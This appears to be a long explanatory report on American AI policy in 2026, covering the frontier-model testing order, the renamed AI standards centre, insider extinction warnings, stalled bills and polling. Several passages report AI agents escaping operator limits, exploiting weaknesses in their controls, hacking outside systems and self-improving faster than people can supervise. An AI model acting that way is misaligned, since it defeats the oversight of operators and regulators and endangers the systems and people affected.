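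Anthropic's newest models could carry out cyberattacks, which then made the government's hands-off policy much harder to sustain. National security officials wanted to see such models before the public did. Trump was due to sign an order on testing on 21 May, but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) says the change of plan reportedly followed calls from Sacks and other technology leaders. eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* reports that the government's period for examining a model before release fell from 90 days to 30.

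Trump signed the shorter version of the order on 2 June. It asks developers to give the government early access to their most powerful models, up to 30 days before wider release according to Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Companies may refuse, and the order rules out compulsory licences. Agencies had until 1 August to work out the details, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

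The Commerce Department was already testing unreleased models before Trump's AI cybersecurity order, through agreements that began under Biden (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) therefore overstates the change when it calls the order the administration's first direct involvement in testing models before release. The order was new in moving intelligence and security officials to the centre of the work, and Ropes & Gray describes secret benchmarks under the National Security Agency.

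Later in June the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions that forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* places the restrictions after the Pentagon dispute, but the sequence doesn't prove that the dispute caused them. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration. Trump's officials, who had promised to get out of the industry's way, were now deciding who could use its best products.

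MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* describes a letter of 3 August in which Mark Warner, Kirsten Gillibrand and three other Democratic senators called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". They did not complain that the restrictions were too weak, but warned that customers who could lose access without notice might switch to Chinese models. Fear of losing to China is usually an argument against regulation, but the senators used it to ask for a law with public rules. The White House had met its August deadline for a testing framework but had not published it.

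### What became of the AI Safety Institute

The dispute centres on the US AI Safety Institute, a small public body that the Biden administration set up in November 2023. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency of the Commerce Department that had long avoided party politics. The institute tested models, wrote guidance and worked with researchers and companies through a consortium.

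The change of president affected the US AI Safety Institute's research agreements before it affected the institute's name. Wired reported in March 2025 that a new version of the agreement for consortium members no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills it sought, and asked members to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". Scientists working on AI control could read this as a warning to the whole field, although the objection seems to have been to the work on fairness.

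Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. Five days earlier, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported a plan that kept the word "safety", with a draft press release that left the institute's duties much as they were. So the decision to drop the word came late, and officials evidently had no settled objection to it.

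Its remit changed more than the draft had suggested. The Commerce Department made it the industry's main point of contact in government and told it to assess foreign AI systems, resist "burdensome" foreign regulation and help the United States dominate international standards. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed its focus as spreading AI through the economy, helping American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, and security. Testing for dangerous abilities continued, but as part of a programme to help American companies outcompete foreign rivals.

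#### Directors, reports and agreements

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director, and the White House forced him out within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials acted after realising where he had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, who had served in Trump's first administration, resigned after three months, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director. Burns's removal is the clearest case of the feud with Anthropic harming public safety research, because the centre lost a specialist whom Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes as highly respected. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much AI safety research, so the outlet is not neutral about the centre.

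In May the centre took down an announcement of its agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and Musk's company xAI. In June officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing assessments of individual models while agencies carried out the new order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes a struggle within the administration. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to give security more weight, Sacks feared that heavy testing would slow the industry, and other officials resented Cairncross for giving a new group work that the centre already did. OpenAI wanted a stronger centre.

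The ban on publication hurt outside researchers most. Staff continued to test models, but nobody outside the government could check or learn from their results. Transformer found that the companies' own reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses discovered by Britain's AI Security Institute but none discovered by the American centre. The reason might be secrecy as much as poor work, since the centre may not allow companies to publish what it finds.

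The centre changed its name again after Trump ordered the government in September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Yadav, *Trump officially renames Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'*). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an AP report published by ABC News, cites two former officials who say that the White House has asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to Trump might bring the centre more influence and money.

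The AP report also describes the centre as no longer publishing its research, which is only partly true. In December, NIST was inviting comments on the centre's draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. On 16 October, the centre, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents.

The October guidance is effectively about loss of control, though it doesn't call it that. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant action that nobody instructed and that breaches the limits its operator set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an agent obeying a hacker's hidden instructions doesn't count, because the agent itself must have departed from its task. The guidance advises companies to assume that agents will often find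 and exploit weaknesses in their controls. Researchers who worried about AI safety in 2014 would recognise this problem, but the office that wrote the guidance no longer has "safety" in its name.

#### Money

Party politics has changed the centre's name, priorities and leaders, but hardly its budget. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. The administration had requested $831.9 million for the whole of NIST that year, about $628 million less than before (NIST, 2025). The Republican-controlled Congress instead gave the agency $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI, according to House members' *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Trump signed the spending law on 23 January 2026 (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026).

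Congress set a minimum for spending on NIST's AI work as a whole but only a maximum for the centre. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes a direction to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI and "up to" $10 million on the centre.

| Budget | Amount a year | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The centre's appropriation | $10 million | Law for fiscal 2026 |
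| The centre's appropriation plus its share of a two-year federal loan | About $15 million | Available in 2026 |
| House bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis | $20 million | Passed in committee |
| What the bill's sponsor thinks it needs | About $100 million | Proposal |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Roughly $80 million to $90 million | Current |

The British figure is based on two comparisons. AP puts the centre's $10 million at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer, which counts the loan, puts British funding at almost six times American funding. Britain's institute also has more than three times the staff.

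The House bill comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and the House science committee approved it unanimously. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million and then withdrew it. Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, would have voted for it. She had opposed California's SB 1047, so her record shows that a politician can reject a liability law and still want the government to test AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Obernolte in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when the new fiscal year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*, so the larger sums are still proposals.

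### Where the party line breaks

Democrats tend to accept formal regulation of AI more readily than Republicans, who generally divide according to whether they distrust the government or the technology companies more. The simpler description, that Republicans oppose AI safety and Democrats support it, fits a few documents, such as Biden's order, the 2024 platform and Vance's speech. It does not predict who supported SB 1047, who removed the moratorium, or which president asked for 30 days with each new model.

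The American Conservative divides the American right roughly into AI sceptics, techno-optimists and a business-friendly middle. The sceptics include established governors such as Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah as well as populists like Josh Hawley, and many of them want limits on chatbots for children or on new data centres. The techno-optimists are the smallest group, but they have money and access to the White House. The business-friendly middle tends to offer small concessions, such as asking data centres to pay for their own electricity, while opposing tougher limits. The right is also divided, along different lines, over selling advanced chips to China.

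This scheme leaves out officials such as Cairncross and Bessent, who took part in the argument over the June order. They were not populists and had no quarrel with business. They wanted government testing because a model that can break into computer networks is a national security problem, and conservatives usually trust the state more on security than on anything else. They had moved AI testing into a field where Republicans are comfortable with federal power. In Jacobson and colleagues' terms, this was subsystem shopping, whether or not anyone planned it. The move made testing acceptable to a Republican president, but it also brought secrecy, and it favours attention to the risks that security agencies already understand.

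Democrats disagree about who should write the rules. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a wide-ranging bill called the Great American AI Act, with $100 million for the centre and a licensing system for independent auditors, whose advice companies would not have had to follow. Most Democrats objected to a clause overriding state laws, and in Transformer's view that clause all but ended the bill's chances in this Congress. These Democrats gave up stronger federal testing to protect the right of states like California to go further on their own, and many Republican governors would have made the same choice.

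## What happened when AI company insiders raised the alarm in September 2026?

Congress was already working on several AI bills in the summer of 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) dates two of them to 23 July. One was the Frontier Act, by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and the other would require developers to keep a "kill switch" for their systems. In the Senate, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar had an AI safety bill from 2023. On 3 September, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their proposed ban on superintelligence. Five days later, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X.

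### A resignation and an essay

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first large stage of building a language model. He wrote in a post that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, and that people at Anthropic had grasped them but felt they had to reach superintelligence first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that the post drew more than 125 million views.

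Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

Coxon described what his colleagues thought could happen by 2030 and gave no probability, while Hubinger gave his own estimate for a period ending in 2036. WLRN's guide combined the two claims, quoting Coxon as saying that AI could "kill us all in a decade". Hubinger's figure is more than double the 5% that a typical AI researcher gave in Katja Grace's 2023 survey, so "the people building AI" was too broad a description of those who shared the fear.

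Both men also said that current models could not cause extinction. Coxon told CNN that the worst they could do was hack into something and damage infrastructure. He was frightened by the prospect of a future system that improved itself faster than people could supervise it. But the extinction line was "the one that traveled", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

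On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that, since roughly that summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, which engineers call recursive self-improvement. This could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. It did little economic damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, just as badly behaved, could take over the entire internet.

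He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with legal help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

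Amodei insisted that pacing did not mean halting. He thought the 2023 call for a pause made little sense, because studying the weak models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Andrew Ng had made a similar point about timing in 2015, but Amodei concluded that the time had now come.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all agreed with him that weekend. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and told Fortune that, because of safety concerns, the company would not go public before 2027. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan in his reply, and that Musk made no commitments.

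### The reaction in Washington

Trump was in Ireland that Sunday and blamed the warnings on "negative forces". On Monday 14 September he posted about them repeatedly. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes him calling the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a "HOAX" and suggesting that the people who wanted guardrails had also warned about climate change, which he calls a hoax too. Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, reports that he compared the warnings with the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He claimed there was a conspiracy that pleased only China, and told "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware.

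In the same posts, Trump took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which is hard to reconcile with calling the danger a hoax. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the industry's chips, agreed with Trump about the alarmism when Trump phoned him during a podcast interview.

Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, argued that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China", and that the AI labs should police themselves. He did not call the danger a hoax. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes David Sacks telling the companies to "go ahead" and slow down, and to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission.

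JD Vance took a similar line on 15 September, saying that firms "building Frankenstein" should stop voluntarily. Mint's overview of the politics treated this as a mixed message from the administration, since Trump had just denied the danger, while Stan listed Vance among Trump's supporters. Both readings are fair, because Vance accepted that the companies might be building something dangerous but proposed no law to stop them. His advice suits a single frightened company much better than a whole industry, because a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, and companies that agree to stop together would probably need a waiver from antitrust law. Amodei had asked the government for help with that.

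The Democratic leaders in Congress, Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, called for urgent action, but the party was also courting the industry. On the day of Trump's posts, Barack Obama, Kamala Harris and Nancy Pelosi endorsed Project Blueprint, an effort to repair the party's relations with technology companies and promote what Harris called "sensible" oversight. Mint reports that the project's backer, the investor Ron Conway, has also supported Leading the Future, the network that helped weaken state AI laws.

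The following day Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington conference of people alarmed by the speed of AI. Both attacked technology "oligarchs" and demanded urgent legislation to slow them down. Sanders wanted an immediate pause until scientists had set safety rules, while Bannon wanted slower development and a national regulator.

### Gamblers, oligarchs and traitors

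Coxon's main charge was recklessness, though extinction got the attention. He also questioned who had the right to take the risk, calling the race "a hubristic gamble" that people should not be launching "from a private company's Slack". Amodei preferred to talk about speed, which implies that the companies should slow down but not that they have no right to be in the race.

Sanders and Bannon's talk of oligarchs has a political advantage over both, because someone who finds extinction far-fetched can still resent a few billionaires deciding everyone's future. Its drawback is that it makes villains of Amodei and Altman, whose testimony is some of the best evidence campaigners have.

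Trump's two accusations against the same researchers are hard to reconcile, since a hoaxer invents things and a leaker reveals true ones. The posts were still politically effective, because few people have studied recursive self-improvement but nearly everyone has taken a side on impeachment and climate change. In the terms that Jacobson and colleagues use for state laws, Trump was giving an unfamiliar problem a familiar partisan definition. The Defense Department joined in with a post that read "Americanism, not effective altruism", according to Texas Public Radio.

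The argument about China is stronger because it works even if the danger is real. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the risk may remain while the lead changes hands. Trump's opponents had three answers, and they conflict:

- Amodei thought the United States could keep its lead while slowing down, and negotiate with China.
- Sanders wanted a treaty, and cited Ronald Reagan's nuclear agreement with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.
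- Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI, asking, "So why are we letting the Chinese Communist Party drive us?"

The evidence is weaker for Trump's claim that only China welcomed the warnings. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. *Trump* (2026), a commentary on the conservative site RedState, still raised the possibility that Beijing was exploiting American panic. It also reproduced Hubinger's post in full and left open whether the critics had a point, so some of Trump's supporters read the warning alongside the rebuttal.

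### Witnesses with something to sell

Outsiders had been giving similar warnings since 2014, and sceptics could always reply that those outsiders had never built such a system. They could not say the same of Coxon or Hubinger. Even Sacks conceded, "I don't see what you see in the lab." *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week.

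Other campaigners also drew on the warnings. On 16 September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a coalition's letter to Senate leaders that cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" and described the risks as "catastrophic and plausibly existential". The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, none of which is mainly concerned with human extinction.

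"Whistleblower" is a loose word for Coxon, however. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared that pressure to win the race would force companies to cut corners. He revealed his colleagues' state of mind. That is useful evidence about whether the fear is sincere, and Hubinger's reply supports its sincerity, but the fear could still be mistaken.

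Coxon is also the hardest of the insiders to accuse of a financial motive, because he left after four months and Anthropic's shares vest after six. Amodei is easier to accuse, because Anthropic had already filed confidential draft papers for a share sale. Alberto lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the ways people read Amodei's essay. The essay gives some support to that reading, since it promises that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Disagreements with Anthropic also put the Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar bill on hold at one stage, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026). The delay looks bad for a company that was calling for regulation, though Anthropic may have disliked this bill and sincerely wanted another.

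The critics disagreed about what the selfish motive was. Trump asked why any industry would seek rules that would drive it "into oblivion and bankruptcy", which implies the request was foolish rather than greedy. Sacks thought the companies feared "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He may well be right, but companies only have reason to fear such lawsuits if such attacks are possible.

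### What became of the bills

| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Require audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | 11 co-sponsors by November. Trahan is rewriting it, perhaps without Obernolte |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Make developers submit models to the government for testing | Sponsors asked for a vote in September. Congress has not passed it |
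| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar) | Create a legal duty to take reasonable steps against harm, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws | Talks stalled in September. Cruz hopes for agreement in the next Congress |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Ban superintelligence, and pause advanced AI until a new department has written rules | Introduced in both houses in September |

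Nearly all of these proposals predate the warnings. LaCasse (2026), citing Semafor, wrote that Coxon's resignation largely motivated the Senate bill, but the bill revises one that Thune and Klobuchar introduced in 2023. The insiders' warnings made the older proposals more urgent. Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, for example, used the warnings to press for a vote on their existing bill, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

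The urgency lasted about three weeks. Gold reported momentum, then wrote a day later in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) that senators were divided over how far to go. Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing before its election recess. By 29 September the Senate talks had stopped. Cruz said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

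One obstacle was preemption. The Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), whereas the ARI coalition wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed. Brad Carson, co-founder of the Anthropic-backed Public First Action, expected supporters would also have to compromise on how easily the government could shut down a model and whether a bill should cover matters such as children's use of chatbots.

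Definitions are another difficulty. The Frontier Act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or at least $1 billion in damage, far short of extinction. The signs of superintelligence in the Sanders and Casar bill include speeding up AI research and breaking into secure systems without authorisation, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Models broke into secure systems in the summer of 2026, so if any one sign is enough, the bill would ban systems that already exist. Some people who build these systems support the bill anyway, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer quoted in AP's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

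The month's only signed agreement came from the White House. On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives, including Amodei and Musk, signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", his new name for AI. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of protection: internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of the company's board. The controls are meant to stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Two weeks after the "hoax" posts, Trump had agreed to precautions against some of what the insiders feared. None of the four layers limits how fast companies develop models, and he called the accord only "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

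Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan's rewritten Frontier Act would override only weaker state laws and would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. The Democratic senator Maria Cantwell would make companies report unsafe self-improvement, and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed would ban it. The focus on self-improvement is probably the clearest effect the warnings had on legislation, since it was central to both Coxon's and Amodei's.

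In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would include "speed limits" on self-improvement, but he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. Carson, whose group receives funding from Anthropic, predicted in September that every Democratic presidential candidate in 2028 would support "a pause of some kind".

Lawmakers have not even decided which committee should handle AI. In October, Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on it, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. In early December, AP found no consensus on what a final law should contain. The pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes most legislation needs, and the president,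 who calls the danger a hoax, can veto whatever passes.

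## How does the American public divide?

Voters divide over AI differently from politicians in Washington. Most Democrats and most Republicans think AI is risky, but their views diverge as the questions become more political. Headlines about public opinion on AI often obscure this because they combine four questions: whether AI is dangerous, whether government should slow or regulate it, whom people trust to do that, and how much these issues affect their vote.

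The party gap depends on which of these questions a pollster asks. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults for the University of Wisconsin–Madison in October 2025. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) covers 1,330 citizens interviewed in February and March 2026. Anderson and Bishop's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) uses a Pew Research Center survey of 3,605 adults from March 2025, and Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) uses another from June 2026. Politico's poll, which the London firm Public First ran online among 2,064 adults on 13–15 September 2026, groups people by their 2024 vote instead of by party. The Politico figures here come from Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026).

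| What people said | Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI is very or extremely risky for society | Eom and colleagues | 49% | 47% | 2 points |
| I am more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center, 2026 | 56% | 49% | 7 points |
| The risk that AI destroys humanity is at least moderate | Politico | About 70% | 61% | About 10 points |
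| AI development should pause | Politico | 58% | 44% | 14 points |
| I trust the US to regulate AI effectively | Anderson and Bishop | 36% | 54% | 18 points |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
| Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 73% | 8% | 65 points |

Different firms asked these questions at different times, so a two-point gap and a seven-point gap are not meaningfully different. The overall pattern is more reliable. The last row is the most informative because it shows that when a question names Trump and Harris, most people answer based on their view of the two candidates.

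The Annenberg survey found a 65-point partisan gap on AI regulation. This was the smallest gap among the eight issues tested, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. Majorities of both parties believed government had done too little, but the gap on that question was still 24 points. These results don't support the conclusion in ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* that the partisan gap on AI regulation "shrinks to almost nothing".

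### Concern has changed sides

Since 2021 Pew has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table gives the share who were more concerned. Pew counts independents with the party they lean towards.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
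| Republicans | 45% | 45% | 59% | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| Democrats | 31% | 31% | 46% | 46% | 51% | 56% |

Overall concern was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, but it fell by ten points among Republicans and rose by ten among Democrats, turning a 13-point Republican lead into a 7-point Democratic one. Party totals cannot show how much of this shift came from party sorting and how much from people changing their minds.

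Pew found that concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats between 2023 and 2026 and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties hardly changed. I would expect this pattern if people were taking cues from their own side, because committed partisans are the most likely to hear those cues, but it doesn't prove that they were.

Republican concern had fallen nine points by June 2025, long before Trump denounced an "AI Hoax". Democratic concern did not change between 2023 and 2024, then rose ten points over the two surveys Pew ran after Trump returned to office. Democrats may be reacting to who is in charge of AI policy as much as to the technology.

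Democrats have also overtaken Republicans in expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years. By June 2026, 68% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats did. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026), which uses Gallup's panel of workers, finds no clear party difference through 2025 in workers' fear of losing their own jobs, but a gap of 4.2 points by early 2026. Democrats use AI at work more often than Republicans do (30.1% are frequent users, against 25%), so unfamiliarity does not explain their worry. Education and type of job account for most of the difference in use.

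### The fear of extinction

Concern about AI in daily life could mean anything from deepfakes to unemployment. The polling firm YouGov asks more narrowly how concerned people are about the possibility that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and 2026.

| Concerned that AI will end humanity | 2023 | 2026 | Change |
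| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberals | 42% | 61% | +19 |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% | −1 |
| Liberals minus conservatives | −3 | +17 | +20 |

Of the 20 points, 19 come from a rise among liberals and one from a fall among conservatives. In a sample of about 2,000 people, a subgroup the size of conservatives has a margin of error of roughly four points, so their one-point fall could easily be chance, as could their small lead in 2023. The rise among liberals is much too big to be chance. Conservatives did not become complacent about extinction, even though Pew found conservative Republicans growing more relaxed about AI in general.

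Trump's "hoax" posts of 14 September cannot explain this trend. YouGov had published the figures by the following day, so nearly all of its interviews, and probably all, took place before the posts. Politico interviewed people from the day before the posts to the day after, so its poll can't isolate their effect either.

*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* reports a YouGov poll with The Economist, taken on 18–21 September, after the posts. In it, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI "very serious". That 24-point party gap is much wider than the others on danger. The posts may have contributed, but "very serious" is also a stricter test than "concerned", and two parties can agree that a risk exists while differing over how bad it is. Measuring the effect of the posts would require asking the same question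 before and after them, preferably of the same people.

The level of concern about extinction by AI is less reliable than the trend. When YouGov (2023) first asked 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Critics objected that earlier questions had primed people by raising the prospect of machines overtaking human intelligence and quoting the pause letter's warning of "profound risks". A few days later YouGov repeated the question with 1,000 citizens. This time it asked about the pause after the extinction question, let people say that extinction was impossible, and listed eight other threats. The result was again 46%. In November YouGov (2023) got 43%.

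Before the retest mentioned specific causes, it asked about the end of the human race from any cause, and only 43% of respondents were concerned. Yet 46% were concerned about AI ending it and 66% about nuclear weapons. Naming a cause makes extinction easier to imagine, much as it did for the AI researchers whom Katja Grace's team asked about loss of control. AI came fifth of the nine threats, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. Someone who is "concerned" may think extinction is likely, or very unlikely but dreadful.

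Americans' views on the danger of AI differ more by age than by party. In YouGov's retest, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Eom and colleagues found a gap of two points between the parties on the risk to society, and 13 points between the youngest adults (57%) and the oldest (44%). They introduced AI to respondents with examples such as self-driving cars and music recommendations, so respondents were probably not thinking mainly about superintelligence.

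### Slowing down, until China comes up

In Politico's poll, 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 48% wanted to pause development to reduce the risks. Another 31% wanted to continue and 22% were unsure. Just 13% of Harris voters and 16% of Trump voters were unsure, so people who voted for neither must have been unsure much more often.

Trump voters were nearly as likely as Harris voters to see AI as dangerous, but clearly less likely to want a pause in its development. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's explanation that many Trump voters also put a high priority on keeping America's lead over other countries. Respondents disagreed over whether it was acceptable to slow down and risk falling behind.

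An AP-NORC poll from the same month had similar results. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Majorities of both parties wanted government to keep AI under human control, and Republicans cared more than Democrats about competing with China. Overall, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, close to the two-thirds Pew had found in June, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*. The questions may have differed, but the comparison gives no sign that the summer's security incidents and the September warnings added many people to the majority who already thought so.

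The trade-off in a question can matter more than the date.

| Choice offered | Who paid, and when | Caution | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow AI down, or speed it up | AI Policy Institute, 2023 | 72% | 8% |
| Develop carefully to manage risks, or advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | Fox News, December 2025 | About 80% | About 20% |
| Pause to reduce risks, or continue | Politico, September 2026 | 48% | 31% |
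| Develop responsibly even if China takes the lead, or stay at the frontier | Center for Data Innovation, 2024 | 35% | 43% |

The Fox News and Center for Data Innovation questions both mention China, but they drew almost opposite answers. Respondents to the Fox News question could choose caution without accepting that China would win, while the centre's question made that loss explicit. Together, the results suggest that Americans favour caution by a wide margin when it appears to have no downside, but divide when it has one.

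A trade-off reduces support for AI safety rules only if people object to it. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults on 24–27 September 2026, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The question mentioned slower development but not an advantage for China.

Some changes in wording barely affect poll results. In its 2023 retest, YouGov randomly gave people one of three questions about a six-month pause. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% when the question cited the technology leaders' letter, and 60% when it cited both the letter and its critics. But the original poll had found 69% support days earlier with the wording that got 61% in the retest. The difference may come from the order of the questions, the sample, or the letter fading from the news.

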